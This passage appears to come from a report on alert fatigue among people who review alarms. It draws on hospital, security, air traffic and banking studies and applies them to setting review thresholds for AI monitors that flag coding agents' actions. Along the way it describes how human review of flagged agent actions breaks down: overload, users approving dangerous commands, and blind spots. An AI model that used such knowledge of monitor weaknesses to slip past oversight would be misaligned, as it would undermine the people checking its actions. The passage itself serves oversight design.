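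It's also unclear which way rarity would move a reviewer's criterion. A T is clearly different from an L, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an agent went beyond its instructions. When a category has vague boundaries and people get no feedback, they sometimes widen it as examples become scarce. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether research proposals were ethical. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants called more of the ambiguous ones unethical. Reviewers of AI flags also read text, judge vague categories and get little feedback, so they might start escalating trivial cases. But they also know that real dangers are rare, and in other experiments that knowledge was enough to make people demand more evidence.

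The card fraud experiments suggest that expectations can matter more than the actual share of bad cases. When the three analysts saw only the payment details, their criterion was about 0.7 in the sample where half the payments were fraudulent and about 0.5 in the sample where 15% were. The low-prevalence effect would predict a higher criterion in the second sample. The analysts may have judged both samples by the fraud rate they knew from their jobs, though with three people and two different sets of payments, the difference could also be chance. If reviewers of AI flags also judge by the rate they are used to, a company that makes its monitor more precise may have to tell them, or they will keep assuming that most of its flags are false alarms.

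## What happens to people who review alerts all day?

Laboratory sessions rarely last more than a few hours, but nurses, doctors and security analysts answer alerts for years, alongside other work, and their mistakes have real consequences. Studies of these workplaces show that people often respond less when alerts pile up. The reason is harder to establish because the number of alerts, the share that are false and the number of repeats tend to rise together. The best remedy depends on the cause. Hiring more reviewers would help if there are too many alerts, but not if people have stopped believing them. If the problem is repetition, a company could merge the repeats without changing the threshold.

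### Alarms at the bedside

A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds at a San Francisco medical center for 31 days. They counted 2.56 million, including silent messages on the screen. The audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

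Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recordings and judged 88.8% of them false. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can set off a false alarm. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

The hospital's own settings added to the number of alarms. The manufacturer's default for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, was a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to a beep, so patients who had this rhythm all the time set off alarm after alarm. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding an alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops. An AI monitor could have a similar fault if it flagged every command from an agent that has standing permission to do something unusual.

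Drew and colleagues counted alarms and didn't count nurses' responses to them, but they describe a patient's death that the press reported in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alarms went off before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Only 13% of alarms in intensive care and 1% on a general ward were actionable. The table shows how long nurses took to look in on a patient when a potentially critical alarm went off and no clinician was in the room. It groups these times by how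 many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

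In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long after 80 or more nonactionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest tenth of responses took more than an hour. The bottom row is the least certain because it is based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

These delays could reflect fatigue or good judgment. A nurse who has checked the same child ten times and found nothing wrong has reason to expect the same the eleventh time. Nurses outside the room had little other information, because the text message to their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor". If the cause were fatigue, the nurse would probably also be slower to reach a different child, but the study didn't test this. The study was also too small to adjust for workload, and a patient who sets off many alarms may keep a nurse busy in other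 ways.

A later study filmed 38 nurses at a children's hospital for 551 hours. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. That 0.4% precision is about half that of the loose threshold in the million-action example. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the nurses still responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms.

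Workload and tiredness also seem to affect response times. Nurses with one patient took 3.5 minutes to respond, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more than one. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours if the increase compounded. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* also reports that nurses were faster if they had previously responded to an alarm that needed intervention. This fits the laboratory finding that people respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. Nurses with less than a year's experience were also faster. Perhaps years of false alarms make nurses slower, or experienced nurses are better at recognizing the alarms that can wait.

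### Reminders that keep coming back

Medical software also interrupts doctors with reminders about care a patient is due and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed about 1.6 million of these alerts, which 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City received over three and a half years. They tested two explanations for alert fatigue. If clinicians are overloaded, they should accept a smaller share of alerts when they get more of them. If they become desensitized, they should respond to a new alert often at first, then less and less.

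The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, 30% less for each extra reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no measurable difference.

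The 30% drop may be due more to limited time than to reduced attention. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians have time to act on only a fixed number per visit, going from 3.2 to 4.2 reminders would lower the acceptance rate by 24%, even if they read every reminder with the same care. That is within the study's margin of error of 18 to 40%. Whether the drop is 24% or 30%, the extra reminder wouldn't lead clinicians to act on more reminders in total.

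When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats. This may also have an innocent explanation, which is that their first decision was still correct. Similarly, a reviewer who closed a flag yesterday because an AI agent's backup script was harmless will probably close the same flag today. That saves time as long as the script is the same, but the reviewer may not notice if someone has changed it.

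Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. Only one of six newly introduced reminders showed an early peak followed by a decline. It was for flu shots in older patients, many of whom had probably been to another provider by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and the paper cites a study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

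The evidence on volume is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. But pharmacists at one hospital overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterward. The remaining alerts were both fewer and more relevant, so it's unclear which change helped.

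Clinicians who accept fewer alerts aren't necessarily giving worse care, because many overrides are correct. Ancker and colleagues had too many alerts to check which ones clinicians should have accepted. In a smaller study they cite, experts judged whether overrides of one kind of drug warning were appropriate. The only factor that predicted inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence that unimportant alerts cause mistakes, because the study separated inappropriate overrides from correct ones.

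### Asking people about fatigue

Some researchers measure fatigue by asking staff about it. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that there is no agreed way to do this, and the answers don't always follow the number of alarms. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, which surveyed 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month scored no differently from those who worked less. In another intensive care unit, recorded alarms fell from 64,500 to 49,319 after a pilot project changed the default alarm settings. The project's title gives its conclusion, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*. However, only 24 nurses answered both surveys, and a cut of about a quarter still left them with a lot of alarms.

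People can also stop feeling fatigue because they have stopped paying attention to alerts. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff didn't get effective alerts and so didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". A survey of flag reviewers could likewise find no fatigue in a team that closes every flag without reading it.

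### Security analysts and harmless triggers

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centers and interviewed 21, from seven centers. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Most of the alarms it counts were what another interviewee called benign triggers, in which the software correctly detects a pattern but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a kind of table with "drop" in its name, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. An AI monitor produces a benign trigger when, for example, it correctly reports that an agent deleted a shared branch, but the user had asked for the deletion.

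Analysts need to know a lot about an organization to recognize a benign trigger. At one center, they investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, even though the networking team sat next to them. Analysts said they lost respect for products that didn't explain their alarms, and trusted rules they had written themselves for a particular customer. This suggests that reviewers' trust depends on whether they can check alarms as well as on how often the alarms are false.

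Analysts who distrust alarms may still pass them on. One engineer said that analysts who monitor outside customers tend to pass on many alarms because they're afraid not to. This is the same defensive behavior as in banks, and it moves the false alarms to the customer's staff. When hackers broke into the retailer Target in 2013, by contrast, a detection tool found their malware and a security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that turning off automatic responses is common, because centers that see many false alarms don't want software acting on them.

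Analysts disagree about whether false alarms are a major problem, and interviews show only what they think, not how their decisions change. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) also interviewed people at security centers for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, that study found that analysts don't consider false positives a major problem. Analysts in the two studies may mean different things by "false positive", since someone who regards benign triggers as a normal part of the job might not count them.

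In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations center 30 minutes each to judge six real cases from their own systems. That is five minutes per case, the same time assumed earlier for reviewing each AI monitor flag. The analysts were right 83% of the time. They recognized the two cases labeled as real threats in 19 of 24 attempts, or 79%, close to the 80% assumed for reviewers in the million-action example. But a third of these cases were real threats, far more than in either of that example's queues, and people usually miss more threats when they are rare.

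Only 22 of the analysts' 60 correct verdicts came with a valid explanation. In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed the alarm but just one gave the actual reason, and some said the activity had felt normal. That instinct would fail against an attack that looks normal, and that explanation wouldn't help a colleague who reopens the case. Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's list of its devices. The right answers were not always clear either. The paper classes one case as a false alarm, but classes it as a true alarm in a footnote because the machine involved should never have produced that traffic.

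Half an hour is too short to show fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define one sign of fatigue as a drop in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and a later point. They cite interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues and reports from practitioners as evidence that accuracy falls, but no measurements. Only nine of the 87 core studies in their survey used evidence from real security operations.

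Measuring the decline would be hard because real attacks are rare. Yang (2024) describes data from an American supercomputing center with 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022. The center's records of true attacks go back to 2002 and contain only 227, about one a month. At that rate, a center would need years of records to compare how many attacks its analysts miss early and late in a shift.

### When reviewers abandon the alerts

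Some reviewers stop using alerts altogether. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University collects public health data, such as cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and three reviewers check it for outbreaks and reporting errors. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) report in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* that the group tried an alert system that flagged statistically unusual values, which produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. The reviewers stopped using it and went back to inspecting the data by hand, choosing where to look partly from what they had heard on the news.

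As a result, they missed important events, especially in small regions. The alerts were supposed to give every region the systematic look that stakeholders wanted. Someone who follows the news instead will keep missing events in the same neglected places, rather than missing them at random. If reviewers of AI flags start choosing by instinct, they might likewise read every flag that mentions passwords and never open those from an obscure internal tool.

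There were too many alerts, and they all looked equally urgent, so reviewers couldn't tell which ones to read first. When the alerts they opened were dull, they couldn't tell whether it was a calm day or someone had set the threshold badly. That gave them little reason to continue, particularly as nobody required them to spend a set amount of time on the alerts. Joshi and colleagues later built a replacement that ranks the data, so they had an interest in showing that alerts had failed. There were also only three reviewers, so one person's habits could have shaped the result. Still, the reviewers chose to stop using the alerts, which is stronger evidence than a complaint in a survey.

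### Why did air traffic controllers keep responding?

Air traffic control is the main counterexample to the idea that false alerts teach people to ignore a warning system. When software predicts that two aircraft will come too close, it shows the controller a conflict alert. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar tracks around 497 of these alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true ones more slowly or less often, and aircraft there were no more likely to come too close.

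One likely reason is that controllers were already watching the aircraft. They often acted before the alert appeared, so the alert served as a backup to their own judgment. A controller can also check an alert by looking at the same radar display, without walking to another room or reading a long transcript. Drivers in the laboratory studies could likewise watch the road themselves.

The alerts were also much more reliable than most of the alarms in the other workplaces. About half were true, whereas only 13% of alarms were actionable in the children's intensive care unit and 1% on the ward. Controllers might behave differently with worse alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African system were false over 11 months. But controllers there received only about one alert a day,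 so they faced extremely unreliable alerts without a high volume of them.

Estimates of the false alert rate also vary. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of alerts about conflicts between cruising aircraft were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on how often air traffic controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored might have counted as a nuisance.

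Wickens and colleagues' comparison could detect a difference between facilities with more and fewer false alerts, but not a small delay that affected every controller equally. Still, the result shows that a false alert rate near 50% need not cause a visible cry-wolf effect when people can see the danger for themselves. An engineer who runs a server and gets flags about agents working on it can do this, but a reviewer who sees only flagged transcripts is closer to the nurse outside the room.

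### Backlogs at banks

Banks and their trade groups publish counts of alerts and reports, but these counts don't show whether investigators make worse decisions as alerts accumulate. Large American banks have roughly five to twenty alerts per person each working day, which is low by hospital standards. If bank investigators do become less careful, false alerts and repetitive work are more likely causes than the pace.

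Enforcement cases show that banks can have more alerts than their staff can read. In 2012, a US Senate investigation described a backlog of more than 17,000 unreviewed alerts at HSBC's American bank. Unopened alerts aren't evidence of how attentive reviewers are, but they have the same effect on detection as alerts that reviewers ignore. Backlogs also put pressure on reviewers to close alerts without investigating them, since that is usually quicker.

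A bank can also avoid a backlog of alerts by monitoring fewer transactions. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to money laundering offenses in 2024, American prosecutors said the bank's automated system had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. Transactions the software never checks produce no alerts, so a short queue and punctual reviews can result from poor monitoring. The same would be true at an AI company whose monitor covered only a few of its agents.

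### What does a 93% approval rate mean?

Before Claude Code had an automated check, it asked users to approve commands, and they approved about 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post about the change. That rate alone doesn't show whether they read the prompts. Approving a command is much like a doctor overriding an alert, because the software interrupts and the person goes ahead anyway. Ancker and colleagues cite override rates of 49 to 96% from earlier research, so 93% is near the top of the range.

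But careful users would also approve most prompts, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Real users refused about 70 in 1,000. Many of the refused commands were probably safe but unwanted, for example because the agent had misunderstood the task or the user preferred another approach.

Two users can have the same approval rate but behave very differently. Suppose each sees 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, and refuses 7%. One reads every prompt, and the other refuses at random.

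| | Careful user | Random user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts approved | 930 | 930 |
| Dangerous commands refused (of 10) | 9 | 0.7 |
| Harmless commands refused (of 990) | 61 | 69.3 |

Response times would help a little to tell these users apart. Someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it, although someone who takes a minute may just have been away from the screen. Testing how people respond to a command known to be dangerous is more informative. Anthropic did this with its paid testers, and most of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session. People working on their own files have more to lose and may be more careful.

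The overall approval rate would hardly have changed as the testers got worse at blocking dangerous commands. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, blocking 5% of them instead of 17% would raise the approval rate by about 0.01 percentage points.

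## Where should the threshold for review be set?

One way to set the threshold is to weigh the small effort of a review against the small chance that it prevents a large loss. This comparison is simplest if we assume that reviewers never tire, and it changes a good deal once we account for fatigue.

### A cost rule for tireless reviewers

Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, r the chance that a reviewer recognizes the danger, L the loss that the company then avoids, and c the cost of the review. On average, a review saves p × r × L, so it is worth doing if

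p × r × L > c

The company should therefore flag every action for which p is above c / (r × L).

This rule follows a general principle that Elkan (2001) set out for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the principle to AI agents that must either act on a prediction or ask a person. They prove that if the agent's probabilities are accurate, exactly one threshold minimizes the expected cost. The agent should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. This is the same as the earlier rule if the reviewer is always right.

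Suppose a review costs $10, reviewers recognize 90% of the dangerous actions they see, and catching one avoids a loss of $1 million. A review is then worth its cost if the action has more than a 1 in 90,000 chance of being dangerous. In the million-action example, 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, so an action picked at random has nine times that chance. Without a monitor, the company should therefore review all million actions, spending $10 million a day to avoid $90 million in losses.

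A monitor lets the company skip reviewing the safest actions, but perhaps not many of them. The monitor in the example had a sensitivity d′ of about 3.6. If the bell-curve model holds and each flag takes five minutes to review, the rule gives the following thresholds.

| Loss avoided per catch | Cut-off | Harmless actions flagged | Flags a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 900 | 0.7% | 6,800 | 71 |
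| $1 million | 1 in 90,000 | 12% | 116,000 | 1,200 |
| $100 million | 1 in 9 million | 53% | 532,000 | 5,500 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 900 million | 91% | 912,000 | 9,500 |

The cut-off is inversely proportional to the loss, so for very large losses it drops below the risk of almost any ordinary action. A monitor would have to be extraordinarily good to establish that most of a day's actions each carried a risk below 1 in 900 million. A company that takes catastrophic losses seriously and applies the rule literally will therefore review nearly everything.

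If reviewers never tire, the loose threshold is better than the strict one even when each missed danger would cause only a modest loss. It raises about 9,000 more flags, which cost $90,000 to review. These include 20 more real dangers, of which reviewers catch 18, so the extra review pays for itself if each catch saves more than about $5,000.

A review costs more than the reviewer's wages, because reviewers sometimes stop harmless work. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) includes reviewers' mistakes in its version of the rule. If reviewers wrongly stopped 10% of harmless actions and each stoppage wasted $200 of work, a $10 review would cost about $30. The cut-off for a $1 million loss would then be a probability of about 1 in 30,000.

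### Can a monitor measure a risk of 1 in 90,000?

The rule needs a probability, but a monitor usually produces a score. To convert scores into probabilities, a company has to check what share of the actions with each score turned out to be dangerous. At a risk of 1 in 90,000, the company would have to check several hundred thousand actions to find a handful of dangerous ones. Some monitors, like those METR tested, almost always give either the lowest or the highest score.

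Yu and colleagues had this problem with a far less demanding cut-off. Their software predicted whether the Columbia River would be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon, and a person could check the prediction. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a review, 3 to a false alarm and 100 to a missed warm day. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" was worth checking if it had more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

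Yu and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the chance that a prediction was wrong. One used only the software's stated confidence, and the other combined six kinds of evidence, including how much different models disagreed and how unusual the day's conditions were. The combined estimate was slightly better at ranking predictions by their risk of error, but it cost more (0.57 units a day compared with 0.42) and sent more days to a reviewer (44% compared with 31%). Yu and colleagues had only 1,195 days of data, about 98 of them with errors, to learn what a 1% risk looked like. When the cut-off is very low, an estimate that ranks cases well can still send far too many of them to a reviewer.

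Letting a language model decide when to involve a person creates another problem, because each model has its own hidden threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, along with a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini was as likely to go ahead as to ask a person when the hinted accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano reached that point at about 91%. Without the hint, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the cases tested.

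Instructions helped somewhat. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, and gave it more room to reason, it made the better choice by that measure 87% of the time, up from 65%. These models were judging their own predictions, whereas monitors judge another system's actions. But if monitors behave similarly, a company that replaced one model with another could shift its threshold a lot without changing any setting. It would be safer for the monitor to output only a score and for the company to choose the threshold using cases that people have checked.

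### What a fixed false positive rate leaves out

A team can avoid these estimates by fixing the false positive rate, as METR did when it chose 5%. The team can measure this rate on harmless actions alone, without knowing how common dangerous actions are or how much harm they would cause. A fixed rate also makes monitors easy to compare.

The best rate nevertheless depends on both of those unknowns. A worked example on medical screening in the National Academies' *Appendix D* shows how. The best threshold is the point on the ROC curve where the slope, the extra detection gained for each extra false positive, equals

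(1 − b) × harm of a false positive / (b × benefit of a true positive)

where b is the base rate. In the example, a false positive costs 0.05 years of life and a true positive gains 0.5. If 10% of people have the disease, the slope is 0.9, near the middle of most curves. If only 1% had it, the slope would be 9.9, which calls for a much stricter threshold. A clinic that used the same false positive rate for both groups would be wrong about at least one of them.

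For the monitor in the million-action example, a false positive rate of 0.1% is the best choice only if catching a dangerous action saves about $1,100, and a rate of 1% is best if it saves about $17,000. A company that picks either rate because it sounds reasonable is assuming a dollar value for the harm without discussing it. If it uses the same rate for an agent that drafts meeting notes and an agent that sends payments, it will probably review too many of the first agent's actions and too few of the second's.

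Swets (1992) argued in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* for using decision analysis to fit the threshold to the situation and purpose. Someone still has to decide how bad each kind of error is. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), which applies signal detection theory to airport security, calls this "an inherently subjective value judgment." It is better to base the threshold on a rough figure for L that managers have debated than on a precise false positive rate that nobody can connect to a loss.

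### The price of a reviewer's attention

At a loss of $1 million, the rule calls for 1,200 reviewers. Suppose the company has 11, enough to read the strict queue. It should then rank actions by p × r × L and review from the top until time runs out. The last review that fits sets a price on attention, because any new flag has to displace it. If λ is what the company loses by giving up that review, after subtracting its cost, the rule becomes

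p × r × L > c + λ

With 11 reviewers, the least suspicious flag they read has about a 1 in 98 chance of being dangerous, so reviewing it saves about $9,200 on average. With 105 reviewers, enough for the loose queue, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,500 and the average saving to about $590. Yu and colleagues prove that returns diminish like this whenever the company reviews the most valuable cases first and reviewing one case doesn't affect the others.

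*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) also calculates the value of extra review time, assuming that reviewers never make mistakes. If all errors are equally bad, the best policy it finds is to review the cases closest to a 50% probability. That policy would work poorly for an AI monitor because some errors are much worse than others, and a 1% chance of a disaster can deserve more attention than a 50% chance of a minor problem.

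Reviewers should also concentrate on cases where their answer could change what happens. The expression p × r × L assumes that the action goes ahead unless a reviewer stops it. If software has already blocked the action, a reviewer can only help by letting harmless work proceed, so the value of the review must be calculated differently. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested this idea by letting people review between 5% and 50% of cases. It compared choosing the cases where a person's answer was most likely to improve the decision with choosing those where the software's options were nearly tied. The first method did better at every level of review under one set of rewards, and led or tied at most levels under another. It had no consistent advantage under a third set, which the researchers included as a control.

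When agents pause for approval, a flag takes up a reviewer's time and can also keep other agents waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) values reviewers' attention by the extra waiting that a little more demand on their time creates. This extra waiting can rise steeply. Suppose flags arrive at random and one reviewer handles an average of 12 an hour. By the standard formula for such queues, the average wait is 5 minutes when 6 flags arrive an hour and 25 minutes when 10 arrive. One more flag an hour raises it to 55 minutes. A company that reviews transcripts afterward avoids most of this waiting, though a long backlog gives a misbehaving agent more time to continue.

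### When more flags mean worse reading

So far, r has stayed the same however many flags people read. Suppose instead that reviewers recognize 90% of the dangers in the strict queue but only 50% of those in the loose one. These rates are assumptions because the studies of nurses, doctors and security analysts don't show how quickly recognition falls as the number of AI monitor flags increases.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
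|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | 1,070 | 10,089 |
| Real dangers flagged | 70 | 90 |
| Share recognized (assumed) | 90% | 50% |
| Dangers caught | 63 | 45 |

The loose threshold now catches fewer dangerous actions, even though it flags more of them and takes nearly ten times as much work to review. It catches more only if reviewers recognize over 70% of the dangerous actions in its queue. More generally, whatever the starting recognition rate, the loose threshold catches more if that rate falls by less than 22% in relative terms.

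A fall to 50% is plausible if the company doesn't hire more reviewers. Eleven reviewers can spend five minutes on each flag in the strict queue, but would have only about half a minute for each flag in the loose one.

Fatigue adds another cost to each flag, because every additional flag makes people slightly worse at reading the others. If recognition falls in a straight line between the two assumed rates, each flag added to the strict queue lowers it by about 0.0044 percentage points. With 70 real dangers in the queue and $1 million at stake in each, that small change costs about $3,100, compared with $10 for the review itself. The full rule, with N for the number of real dangers already in the queue, is

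p × r × L > c + N × L × (fall in r for each added flag)

Under these assumptions, the company catches the most dangers with a threshold looser than the strict one. The strict threshold's least suspicious flag has a 1 in 98 chance of being dangerous, but a new flag is worth adding if its chance is better than about 1 in 290. The best threshold produces about 2,300 flags a day, and reviewers recognize 85% of the dangers they read and catch 66. Reading the flags at five minutes each takes about 24 people.

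Under the tireless rule, which assumes reviewers don't tire, a large loss L called for reviewing almost everything. Once fatigue is included, L has very little influence on the threshold, because a larger L increases the value of each new flag and the harm from distraction by the same proportion. If L rose from $1 million to $100 million, the best number of flags would barely change. This is the main reason not to apply the tireless rule to real reviewers.

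The best threshold depends on how reviewers' ability to recognize dangers declines as the number of flags grows. If they recognized 90% of flagged dangers at up to 5,000 flags a day and far fewer beyond that, the best threshold would be the one that produced about 5,000 flags a day. A company has to find this point by measuring how well its reviewers recognize known dangers at different workloads, because it can't work it out by reasoning about costs.

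### Tuning the monitor and the reviewer together

Long before AI agents existed, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analyzed this problem in *Systems with Human Monitors*, looking at alarms in places such as cockpits and power plant control rooms. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods treated the alarm and the operator as two imperfect detectors whose evidence partly overlaps, and showed mathematically that the best setting for the alarm alone is not the best for the pair. They concluded that designers could achieve large gains by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

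The dangerous cases that a looser threshold adds are the ones that looked least suspicious to the monitor, and because reviewers see some of the same evidence, these cases may look innocent to them too. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of the 70 dangerous cases in the strict queue but only half of the 20 extra ones in the loose queue. Even with no fatigue, loosening the threshold would then catch 10 more cases, rather than the 18 expected if reviewers still recognized 90%.

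In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people watch for abnormal states alongside an automated alarm while also doing a tracking task. The person and the alarm used information that was independent, partly shared or fully shared. The study found that the pair became less sensitive as they shared more information, and that the alarm's benefits didn't always outweigh its drawbacks. A reviewer who reads only a summary written by the monitor shares nearly all of the monitor's evidence. Giving the reviewer the agent's original instructions or a view of the affected server might therefore help more than moving the threshold.

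*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) also found an advantage in frequent false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. In one experiment, an automatic alert made as many misses as false alarms. In another, its threshold was lower, and it made four false alarms for every miss. With the lower threshold, pilots were less responsive to the alerts, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that a higher false alarm rate can be justified because of the harm that misses can do.

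This is a good reason not to set a monitor's threshold too high, but the pilots worked in much easier conditions than a flag reviewer does. More than half of the approaching aircraft were real conflicts. Even at the lower threshold, 72% of the simple yes-or-no alerts were true, compared with 6.5% of flags at the strict threshold in the million-action example. The pilots could also check the traffic display themselves. Lowering the threshold may well help when most alerts are true but do harm when almost none are.

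### Software that shares out the cases

A single threshold does not account for differences between reviewers. Researchers in a field called learning to defer build software that assigns each case to a person or a model to judge.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called DeCCaF for teams of fraud analysts. It learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to be right about a given alert. Then it divides each batch of alerts among the analysts and an automated classifier to minimize the expected cost of errors, without giving any analyst more than a set number of cases. It needs only one analyst's decision for each past alert, which is what companies normally have.

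The researchers tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with nine synthetic analysts. In one scenario, a wrongly rejected customer counted about 6% as much as a missed fraud. The classifier alone made mistakes equivalent to 4.6 missed frauds per 100 alerts. Sharing the alerts out at random reduced this to 4.0, and DeCCaF reduced it to 3.4. Across six scenarios, DeCCaF reduced weighted errors by an average of 8.4%, though in one of them it did no better than random sharing.

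DeCCaF limits how many cases each analyst gets, but it assumes each analyst is equally reliable all day. It could therefore keep a team's queue from overflowing without showing the company where to set the limit. Alves and colleagues point out that the software may send the hardest cases to the best analysts, whose results would then look worse. They suggest giving everyone some cases at random, so that the company can compare analysts fairly and keep its estimates up to date.

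A more recent system, FALCON, accounts for reviewer fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person who improves during a short warm-up and then declines with each case, slowly at first and then faster. FALCON learns to consider how sending a case to the person will affect their reliability on later ones, so it may save a fresh reviewer for a difficult case and send an equally difficult later case to the software.

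FALCON's advantage over earlier methods depended on how quickly people tired. On one set of images, its average accuracy was 72.4% when people tired rapidly, and the best alternative's was 67.4%. When people stayed alert, the difference was less than one percentage point. Every method was trained for the fatigue pattern it was tested on, and the averages cover all ways of splitting the work between people and software.

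All of the reviewers were simulated. One test modeled them on real mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON again did best. That 15% relative fall would not be enough to make the strict threshold better than the loose one in the million-action example. But reading mammograms is a different task, and a reviewer working under the loose threshold might see more than 100 flags in a day.

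FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people recover only between sessions. An AI company would be uncomfortable with its policy, because a suspicious action at 4 p.m. would be less likely to reach a reviewer than the same action at 9 a.m. The company could avoid this by bringing in a fresh reviewer when the first one tires. It would need to know roughly when reviewers' performance starts to decline, but it wouldn't need software to learn a new threshold for every hour.

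### A capacity for oversight

Turan combined these ideas in a simulation using the 125 coding-agent actions that the three AI-played reviewers had judged so differently. The simulation assigned a loss of 50 units to letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 to letting through one that needed approval, and 1 to an unnecessary escalation. With a perfect reviewer, the policy with the lowest loss was to escalate almost everything, as the cost rule predicts for large losses.

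Turan then added fatigue to the simulated reviewer, which was always right up to a set number of cases, called the capacity. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each case until it reached 20%.

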